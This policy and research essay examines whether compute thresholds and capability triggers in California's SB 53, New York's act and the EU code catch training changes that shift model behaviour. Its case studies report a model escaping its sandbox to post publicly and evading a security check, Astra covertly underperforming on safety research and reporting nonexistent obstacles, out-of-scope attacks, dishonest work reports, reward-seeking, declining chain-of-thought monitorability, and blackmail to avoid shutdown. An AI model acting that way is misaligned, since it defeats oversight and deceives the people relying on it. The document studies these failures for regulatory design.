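SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

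The act does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. As a result, two companies could make the same change to their training rewards and only one of them would have to report it. Legislators may have had little choice, since any definition they wrote in 2025 would soon have been out of date. In the report, a developer has to summarise the assessments it carried out, which is a weaker duty than the EU code's full re-assessment.

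New York copied the phrase. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely follows California's, with a few important differences. One that could matter here is that the act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This office can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It could, for example, specify that a new reward scheme or a tenfold increase in unattended running time makes a modification substantial. Regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants already sort changes in advance in roughly this way.

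### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers both California's law and the EU code, and follows the code's structure. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may fail. It updates the Model Report if something materially undermines the reasoning. It treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better scaffolding may reveal more.

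OpenAI's wording is narrower than the code's in places. The code refers to capabilities, propensities and affordances, but OpenAI refers only to capabilities, both in its example of further post-training and in its reason for skipping a six-monthly update. Under the code, a change in propensities is enough to rule out that exception. If further RL left a model's capability scores unchanged but made it more likely to work around access controls, the code would require a new report within six months unless another exception applied, while OpenAI's text, read literally, would not.

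The code says that lighter checks "will" happen, while OpenAI's document says that they "may from time to time" happen. The possible triggers are the release of an updated model and any reason to believe that its risk profile has materially changed. "Risk profile" is broad enough to include propensities, so staff could use it to justify a check after a change in rewards. OpenAI calls the document a public summary of its EU framework, and the full version may be stricter.

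The document does not explain when OpenAI considers a model "substantially modified", although California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they decide this. Its closest passage, on Model Report updates, applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

The table shows where five kinds of change appear by name in the rules.

| Kind of change | EU code: trigger points for light checks | EU code: grounds for updating a Model Report | EU code: "similarly safe" test | SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
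|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Only as a stage of development | Yes | No | Counts toward the compute line | Yes, if capabilities materially change |
| Tools | Under affordances | Yes | Under affordances | No | Only as integrations that materially increase risk |
| Inference compute | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Architecture | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Propensities | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

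### A model that stays below the line

Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model pre-trains it with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, tests it on two-hour tasks and releases it. The developer then uses another 5 × 10²⁴ operations for RL on much longer tasks, so that the model can work unattended for two days. This brings the total to 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The model was below California's compute threshold before the RL and is still below it, so the developer does not have to publish anything about the change there. If pre-training had taken 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same RL would have raised the total to 1.03 × 10²⁶, and the law would have covered the model.

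The model's training compute is well above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the developer must consider whether the RL has materially undermined its Model Report. If the report relied on two-hour tests, the RL almost certainly has, and the developer must complete a new assessment before the release. The developer also could not honestly call the new version similarly safe, because two days of unsupervised work allows the model to cause harm in ways that two hours did not.

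Suppose instead that a customer does the RL on a copy of the released weights. Its 5 × 10²⁴ operations are about 8% of the original compute, far below one third, so the customer does not become a provider. The original developer has not changed its model. It might later hear of an incident and update its report, but nobody clearly has to test the two-day version before people use it. A customer that did not know the original compute, however, would compare its 5 × 10²⁴ with 3.3 × 10²⁴ and would count as a provider.

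### How algorithmic progress weakens the lines

This example matters more because many of the most capable models are not far above 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably fewer. According to Kaplan, algorithms had improved so fast that they accounted for most of the growth in capability.

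*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training, so it doesn't leave out a large RL run. But the word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions, and a reply to the post suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be over the threshold. If so, SB 53 would still cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss many of the others.

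Outside estimates also show that the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reproduce the 6.5 × 10²⁵ model a year and a half later with 6.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6^1.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European line. The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Even at threefold a year, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations would need fewer than 10²⁵ in about two years and a month.

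METR's analysis of OpenAI's models is weaker evidence on this point than it first appears. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If better algorithms had caused all of this, a compute threshold would have become outdated in about the time it takes to draft one.

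But OpenAI may have used more compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research to a larger run. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up, and a compute threshold would have captured some of it. METR's earlier finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration is better evidence against relying on compute thresholds.

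Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show how much RL can raise capability without lowering pre-training loss. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pre-training loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 (loss 0.876, score 137) but let through the more capable o3 (loss 0.902, score 149). Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, so scores are only roughly comparable between the companies, but the comparisons here are within each company.

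thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's chart. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pre-training, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. For most of that time, then, the main thing changing was the training method.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training could lead developers to change their method, starting with a smaller base model and applying much more RL. In RL, a single badly designed reward can produce misaligned behaviour that further training then amplifies. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments and has traced some recent incidents to faulty ones. A compute threshold that includes RL, as California's does, gives developers less reason to make that switch.

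### Why legislators still count compute

Compute is easy to estimate before training and harder to dispute than most alternatives. An auditor can check the bills and records for chips and electricity. By contrast, Kaplan points out that a developer could make its pre-training loss look worse with almost no drawback, for example by changing how quickly the model's learning slows at the end of the run. Customers would not notice, because they don't pay for a low loss.

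People can still disagree about which computation to count. The Commission includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, while SB 53 does not mention it. But that question is narrower than whether a change in rewards was "material".

A compute threshold can also work as a first filter to identify the few companies a regulator should examine, with a second test to determine what those companies must re-assess. The EU uses this arrangement. It sets a low threshold, can add models that fall below it, and has a code that refers to post-training and propensities. California's arrangement is weaker because its threshold is higher and it mostly leaves the second test to developers. The state's legislature anticipated part of this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk,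 and that this may call for further laws.

Lowering the compute threshold would cover more models. Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, according to 机器之心. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10²⁵ is about 100 times below the level of leading models. For the many Claude models under 10²⁶, the gap is less than tenfold, so the proposed threshold is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggests. Exempting developers with low revenue from the heavier duties, as SB 53 already does, would address much of his concern about cost.

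By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition. The act directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. Those preferences favour a compute threshold and make it difficult to replace with a test of training method, because outsiders can seldom see how a model was trained.

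## Does evidence from one training method hold under the next?

A rule based only on compute or capability relies on the rest of the safety evidence holding after a change in training. OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about their models in 2026 to test whether it does, and several teams ran relevant experiments. Some findings carried over almost unchanged from one model to the next, but others stopped being true before a single training run had finished.

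### A model trained to keep going

OpenAI's long-running model is a real counterpart to the two-day model. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and some staff were using the model under monitoring.

OpenAI reports that the model got around its sandbox while attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results. In another task, a security check stopped the model, and it got past the check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

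OpenAI had trained this model not to give up. Earlier models usually stopped at such barriers and went back to the user. OpenAI writes that in the speedrun its earlier models were less persistent and did not manage to find a weakness. thezvi objects that a model that looks for a way out and fails is not behaving well. If the earlier models had also been looking, they had a clean record because they lacked persistence, and OpenAI could easily mistake that for respect for limits.

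Part of the trouble was that, as OpenAI found, its models got worse at retaining instructions over long jobs. OpenAI also found that training the new model to retain them kept it aligned for longer. A two-hour test would not show this problem, because it would end before the model began to lose its instructions.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes.

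A capability trigger might well have applied to a model that could solve a famous open problem, but staff would have gone back to tests of ability in response. The written assumption that test tasks are as long as real ones would have stopped holding as soon as OpenAI planned to use the model for longer jobs. In practice, the trigger was a warning sign that appeared while the model was in use, after it had posted to a public site.

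### Staying within the task, from one version to the next

Over a few months of releases, OpenAI's models got worse and then better at staying within the limits of their tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, the company built a new test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra did so 0% of the time.

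AISI found the opposite with the same two models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra completed an attack on a third party outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of runs. Astra's rate dropped substantially when AISI told it that anything not listed was out of scope. OpenAI had drawn its test from an incident it already understood, and the improvement on that test did not extend to AISI's exercises. This fits thezvi's warning, made about the long-running model, that a company can fix one failure after another and leave the underlying tendency in place.

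On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to what the company calls laziness, or stopping before a job is done. But it had also become less truthful about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, speaking of a "trade-off". Training a model not to give up too early can also teach it to continue when it has a reason to stop.

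OpenAI did not yet know what had caused the regression. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, it hoped to run more RL on the same base model, which suggests that it did not blame pre-training.

The existing approach caught the problem in GPT-6.1 without any trigger tied to training method, because OpenAI routinely tests candidates for release. But this depended on OpenAI already having tests for honesty and for staying in scope, and on its treating the model as a new release. If OpenAI had applied the same training as an update to GPT-6 Astra, with no unexpected jump in capability, its Preparedness Framework would not clearly have required a new assessment.

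### Weaker work on safety research

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI learned that Astra was doing poor work for some of the company's safety researchers. The model added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher using it to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved ahead quickly after switching to another model.

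IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes a test in which OpenAI researchers made two versions of each programming task, with the same technical content. They changed only the variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. They scored the work against a list of items that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were essentially the same for both versions.

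OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see what explained the six-point gap. Removing the runs in which Astra openly refused reduced the gap to 5 points. Also removing those in which its reasoning stated an intention to hide that it was helping less reduced it to 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 only when OpenAI also removed every run in which the model had expressed even a passing ethical doubt. Doubt and poor work therefore tended to occur together, but this does not prove that one caused the other, since the runs with doubts may also have had the most awkward tasks.

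An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, to about 9 points. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model is too cautious and treats some of these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them. The company found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities or holding back safety research, although it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. When staff used Astra for everyday work, it decided to help less without telling them in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of requests for capabilities research, counting only decisions stated explicitly in its reasoning. According to a passage from OpenAI's report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the reasoning in most of the sessions that first worried researchers showed no obvious decision of this kind, and the company's monitors raised no alarm.

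The gap was close to zero at the start of Astra's RL and grew to six points during it. In certain tests, one of the RL graders scored the model higher when it quietly did less of the task than when it refused openly or did the whole job. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause. It also suspected a set of fine-tuning examples. After training on them, the model invented permission limits more often. The gap disappeared when researchers subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model's weights. But this unusual operation may alter other things too, and further experiments did not show that the examples alone explained the behaviour.

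A capability trigger would almost certainly have missed this. If safety research made up 5% of the tasks in a general benchmark, a six-point drop on those tasks would lower the overall score by only 0.3 points. Repeating the old behaviour tests would not have found it either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two weeks after the first complaints, presents Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That finding can be correct even though nobody was measuring this failure. A trigger based on a change in rewards could have made staff look again, but they would also have had to design a new test.

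This also affects other safety evidence. If researchers ask Astra to attack a safeguard and it quietly makes a poor attempt, the safeguard looks stronger than it is.

### Two stages of the same training run

OpenAI found its six-point gap in a model it already suspected. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead set out to measure how a tendency they call reward-seeking changes as RL continues. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to identify from its behavior, because it acts just like a well-aligned model whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

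Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing models' beliefs. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and a second world with those preferences swapped. A language model expanded each description into a large collection of memos, news articles, papers and similar documents. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model being tested on each collection, then gave both copies the same coding task, which neither could finish without breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

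They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test. They also had to put the two parties in conflict, because in early trials, models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too, so a change in behaviour did not show whom the model was following.

The size of the effect is the difference between the two copies. Let *f* be the behaviour of interest, here breaking the promise. Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often it occurs when the grader G favours *f* and the developer D favours the opposite, and R(G_¬f, D_f) how often it occurs when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

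Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. The logarithm prevents the measure from being squeezed when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to two saved versions from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Δ therefore rises from about 0.75 to about 4.2. This means that believing the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70.

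The late version might just have been better at absorbing documents. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure with harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. Sensitivity to the grader again rose during training. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, or either group against European law, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents should have raised the effect in those cases too.

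The study covers one run of one model, the strength of the trend varied between tasks, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Still, the result suggests that a trigger based on a change of method could miss a shift in behaviour. Both versions came from the same run, with the same architecture and pre-training, so a developer could say the method had not changed. A good result on the promise-keeping task early in the run would have been out of date by the end. Testing saved versions at intervals would have caught the shift, and so would a limit on how much further RL a safety case allows.

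### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

OpenAI did not set out to make o3 care about graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a way to calculate how RL can make a trait more common even though the reward does not target it. Their derivation leads to the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its simplest form it is

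Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the share of attempts that show it, w is the weight that training gives an attempt, and w̄ is the average weight. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when attempts with the trait do better than the rest.

Suppose a grader checks only whether a model finishes its task, and the model gets round an access control in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, and each round of training changes how common each kind is in proportion to its success rate. Overall, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42% of attempts succeed, and 6% of attempts both succeed and get round the control. After one round, the share that get round it therefore rises from 10% to 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches about 86% after ten rounds.

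Now suppose the developer repairs the tasks so that attempts to get round the control succeed only 30% of the time. The covariance becomes negative, and after ten rounds the share falls from 10% to below 1%. A measurement of the trait under the old tasks would be wrong in both cases, in opposite directions. The developer needs to know how the trait relates to reward under the new tasks. It can estimate this from a sample of attempts before a long run, provided it can recognise the trait.

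The example is much simpler than real training, which changes a model in small steps that also affect related behaviour. Soubki and colleagues tested their estimates on language models trained with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, and found that the estimates closely tracked the changes measured in samples.

The result of RL also depends on how common a trait is before training starts. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's properties before RL affect the result, uses a toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In the example above, a trait that began in 0.1% of attempts instead of 10% would reach only about 5% after ten rounds. A test of 200 attempts at the start would have about an 82% chance of missing it entirely (0.999²⁰⁰). The same RL can therefore give different results on two base models that looked alike in testing.

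Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for identifying and quantifying the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. A developer that knows which pressure spreads a bad trait can change that part of the training and leave the rest alone. Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several RL set-ups and models.

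The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests why. A habit that suits one kind of task earns reward only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards pays off on all of them. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency can be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor. If this holds for large models, adding new kinds of tasks matters for safety even when the graders and the compute stay the same.

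### Reasoning that people can read

Much safety evidence depends on reading what a model writes while it works. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming before it acted, and the share of tests in which it withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) adds that the results relied on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning, and that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have confounded them. The results therefore assume that training leaves the model's reasoning readable and trustworthy and its ability to recognise tests limited, and both assumptions are weaker for later models.

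The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes readable reasoning as useful but fragile. Developers could lose it by scaling up RL that rewards only results, by rewarding reasoning for how it looks, or by adopting architectures that reason in internal numbers instead of text. The paper recommends that developers measure how readable each model's reasoning is and consider the result when deciding how to train and whether to deploy.

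OpenAI has since found Astra harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly in tests that told the model to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, was harder still to monitor in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. Astra also uses recurrent depth, an architectural technique that lets a model do more of its computation internally before it writes anything. OpenAI says the technique explains little or none of the decline in monitorability. But architecture and post-training changed in the same model, and outsiders cannot separate their effects.

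Models' awareness of being tested causes a similar problem for behaviour tests. Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it might be under evaluation, and Transformer points out that the true rate may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of tests overall, but never in tests they recognise. If one recognises 50% of its tests and the other 90%, they misbehave in 0.01 / 0.5 = 2% and 0.01 / 0.1 = 10% of the tests they don't recognise, a fivefold difference that a developer comparing their overall scores would miss.

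Readable reasoning is therefore a good candidate for a trigger of its own. Developers can measure it on each new version, it affects how much they can rely on several other kinds of evidence, and they cannot detect its loss from a general capability score.

### Evidence that carried over

GPT-6.2 is also the best recent example of safety results carrying over from one model to the next. It and its smaller counterpart performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, particularly those involving long sequences of actions. A developer could have predicted most of GPT-6.2's results from Astra's, but not that the new models would more often fail to mention known obstacles when reporting their work, or that they would be easier to jailbreak until OpenAI adjusted them.

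Capability rose over the same period. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for self-improvement, and thezvi describes its gain on the company's NanoGPT test as a huge jump. Tendencies can therefore stay roughly level while capability rises. thezvi is less reassured, because more capable models recognise tests more easily, so equal scores may hide worse tendencies.

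Some trained traits also carry over to unrelated tasks and persist through later training. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of RL on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction to their normal training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone reduced deception in unrelated tests, and training without any health or science data still improved the health results. Later fine-tuning on harmful material eroded the traits less than it did in an ordinary model. If this holds at scale, evidence about such a model's honesty should hold up better after a modest change in training than the GPT-6.1 case suggests.

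Flawed training can make a model behave worse in some situations but not others. In an experiment at Anthropic, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed RL tasks they could find, many of which a model could pass only by cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks without grading or hacking. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it would drop such refusals if the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader clearly visible.

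So the old evidence about ordinary conversations still held for Hacker Opus, but the evidence about graded work did not. That is more encouraging than the result of a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code became malicious in general. Unusually, tests could also make Hacker Opus look worse than it is in normal use. But this difference depends on which tasks the model treats as graded, and a customer's coding job with automatic checks may closely resemble a graded task.

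Other good results have not yet been tested under the change in training that matters most, reinforcement learning (RL). A team in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained models on documents explaining their intended values before teaching them specific behaviours. In scenarios where an AI agent could protect itself from shutdown by blackmail or theft, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, the researchers say they have not tested the method against stronger training pressure such as RL. A developer that used the method and then ran months of RL could not cite those figures for the finished model.

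### Separating method from capability

In nearly all of these cases, either the change in training or an increase in capability could explain the new behaviour, because a developer that changes its training usually also produces a more capable model. If capability is the cause, a capability trigger is enough. OpenAI's Pachocki has said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*), but that doesn't show how much of a given failure comes from training and how much from capability.

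AISI found that Astra completed attacks outside its task at 4.6 times Sol's rate. Astra may have attempted attacks more often, or it may have attempted them equally often and succeeded more because it was better at hacking. Counting attempts separately from successes would help show which explanation is right.

OpenAI's matched programming tasks are better evidence because the same model did both versions with the same technical content, so a lack of ability cannot explain the gap. The tasks do not explain why Sol showed no such gap. Astra's RL may have created the tendency, or Sol may have been less able to recognise safety research and form doubts about it. The gap grew during RL, which suggests that training caused it, but the model also became more capable during that training. The same objection applies to the two versions of o3.

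A cleaner comparison needs at least four models. The developer trains one copy of a base model with the old method and another with the new one. It saves a weaker and a stronger version from each, choosing them so that the two weaker models score the same on capability tests and the two stronger models do too. It then runs the same behaviour tests on all four. The table gives invented rates of getting round access controls under three possible explanations.

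| Explanation | Old method, weaker | Old method, stronger | New method, weaker | New method, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 2% | 3% | 12% | 15% |
| Capability | 2% | 13% | 3% | 15% |
| The combination | 2% | 3% | 3% | 15% |

A developer usually has only the first and last models, so it sees a rise from 2% to 15% whichever explanation is true. The explanations differ only in the middle two columns. In the first row, a capability trigger would miss the jump from 2% to 12% between two models with the same scores. In the second row, a method trigger would miss the jump from 2% to 13%. In the last row, each change is almost harmless alone, so a developer that tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that making both was safe.

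Distinguishing a model that shows a tendency in 3% of test runs from one that shows it in 12% takes about 130 runs per model, by the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Training costs more than testing, and the developer should train each version more than once, because two runs of the same method can produce models that behave differently. Using small models would make the repeated training affordable, but they may lack the awareness of graders or of testing that some of these tendencies require.

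Hacker Opus and the model with beneficial traits already provide part of the comparison. Each differs from an ordinary counterpart mainly in what the researchers chose to train, and each behaves differently from it. This is fairly strong evidence that a change in method can change a model's tendencies without a large change in capability. The opposite test, in which capability rises and the method stays fixed, is harder to run because developers now get much of their extra capability from more RL. They could run it by giving the same RL to two base models that had different amounts of pre-training.

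## Can the changes that matter be picked out, at a bearable cost?

A developer should reopen its safety evidence after some changes in training method, because those changes alter a model's tendencies while its capability scores stay much the same. But it cannot do this after every adjustment, so it needs a way to pick out the few that matter.

### New to engineers or new to the safety argument

The work a change took and how far it departs from earlier designs don't show whether old safety evidence still holds, though engineers tend to judge changes by them. Recurrent depth changed the architecture considerably, yet OpenAI attributes little or none of Astra's decline in monitorability to it. The main suspected causes of Astra's poor work on safety research were one grader and one set of fine-tuning examples. These were much smaller changes, and few engineers would have called either one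 a new training method.

Staff should check whether any claim in the safety argument relies on what the developer changed. If one does, they reopen that claim. Otherwise, they can just record the change.

The table applies this question to four invented changes. As before, the company wants its model to work unattended on customers' software, and its safety case includes claims about ability, monitoring and conduct.

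| Change | Engineering effort | Claims that rely on what changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a new kind of chip | Months of work | None, if the results match |
| An architecture in which only some parts of the model run for each word | Months of work | Ability; conduct is unclear |
| Deducting points when the model asks the user a question | One line of code | Conduct |
| Deducting points for long reasoning | One line of code | Monitoring and conduct; probably ability |

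Switching to new chips may take a large team most of a year, but no safety claim depends on the chips. Staff only have to check that the old and new hardware give nearly the same results.

The company deducts points for questions because its customers dislike interruptions. But its conduct claim says that the model stops and asks when an access control blocks it, and the new reward penalises asking. The deduction for long reasoning, meant to save money, does more damage to the safety evidence. The monitor reads that reasoning, and a model pressed to be brief may leave out the steps that matter. The conduct claim also assumed that the rewards were like the predecessor's, and they no longer are. If the model now reasons less during tests, it may also appear less capable than it is.

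The new architecture is the hardest change to judge. The model still reasons in text, so the monitor can still read its reasoning, but the ability claim is based on tests of the old design. It is unclear whether the conduct claim also depends on the architecture, because the company never wrote that down. The question is harder to answer when the safety case doesn't state what its claims depend on.

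Staff can also miss combinations of changes if they ask the question about one change at a time. Together, the two deductions give the model an incentive to get round an access control and not to write about doing so. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to separate safety cases for stages such as pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

### How nuclear operators sort their changes

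Operators of American nuclear plants have long had to decide which changes need a new safety review. Each operator keeps a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculations behind the conclusion that it is safe. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 sets out when the operator may depart from that description without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Under the US federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), a modification to a nuclear plant counts as a "change" if it affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will accomplish it. A design function is, roughly, a job that equipment has to do to keep the plant safe. The industry body NEI turns this definition into screening questions. If the answer to all of them is no, the operator doesn't have to evaluate the modification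 further.

If a change passes the screen, the operator checks it against eight criteria. Four cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident or malfunction already in the report. Two more cover changes that could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result. The last two concern limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the report's methods of evaluation. If the change meets any of the eight, the operator needs a licence amendment before making it. Otherwise the operator can proceed, but must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change needed no amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

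AI developers could borrow the idea that changing how safety evidence is produced also counts as a change. An operator that alters a method of calculation must show that the results are essentially the same or err on the side of caution, or use a method the NRC has approved for that purpose. Similarly, a developer that rewrites a safety test could run the old and new versions on the same model before comparing new scores with old ones. The written evaluation is also worth copying because it lets a later reviewer check the operator's reasons for not asking permission.

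The screening questions work poorly for language models. An engineer can trace a pump to the functions it serves, but all of a language model's behaviour comes from the same weights, and nobody can tell from a new reward alone which behaviours will shift. For almost any change in training, the answer to "does this affect a safety function?" is "possibly". The criteria about frequency are also hard to apply, because developers seldom know how often a model misbehaves in real use. A developer would therefore have to test the changed model before finishing the screening, which would remove part of the saving.

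The NRC faced a milder version of this problem when nuclear plants replaced analog controls with digital ones. In comments on draft industry guidance, NRC staff cited the agency's review plan, which treats the two as fundamentally different. They noted that reviewers assume common-cause failure is possible in digital systems but not in analog ones. If four backup channels run the same software, one flaw can disable all four. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model, and perhaps uses another copy to monitor them, has the same weakness.

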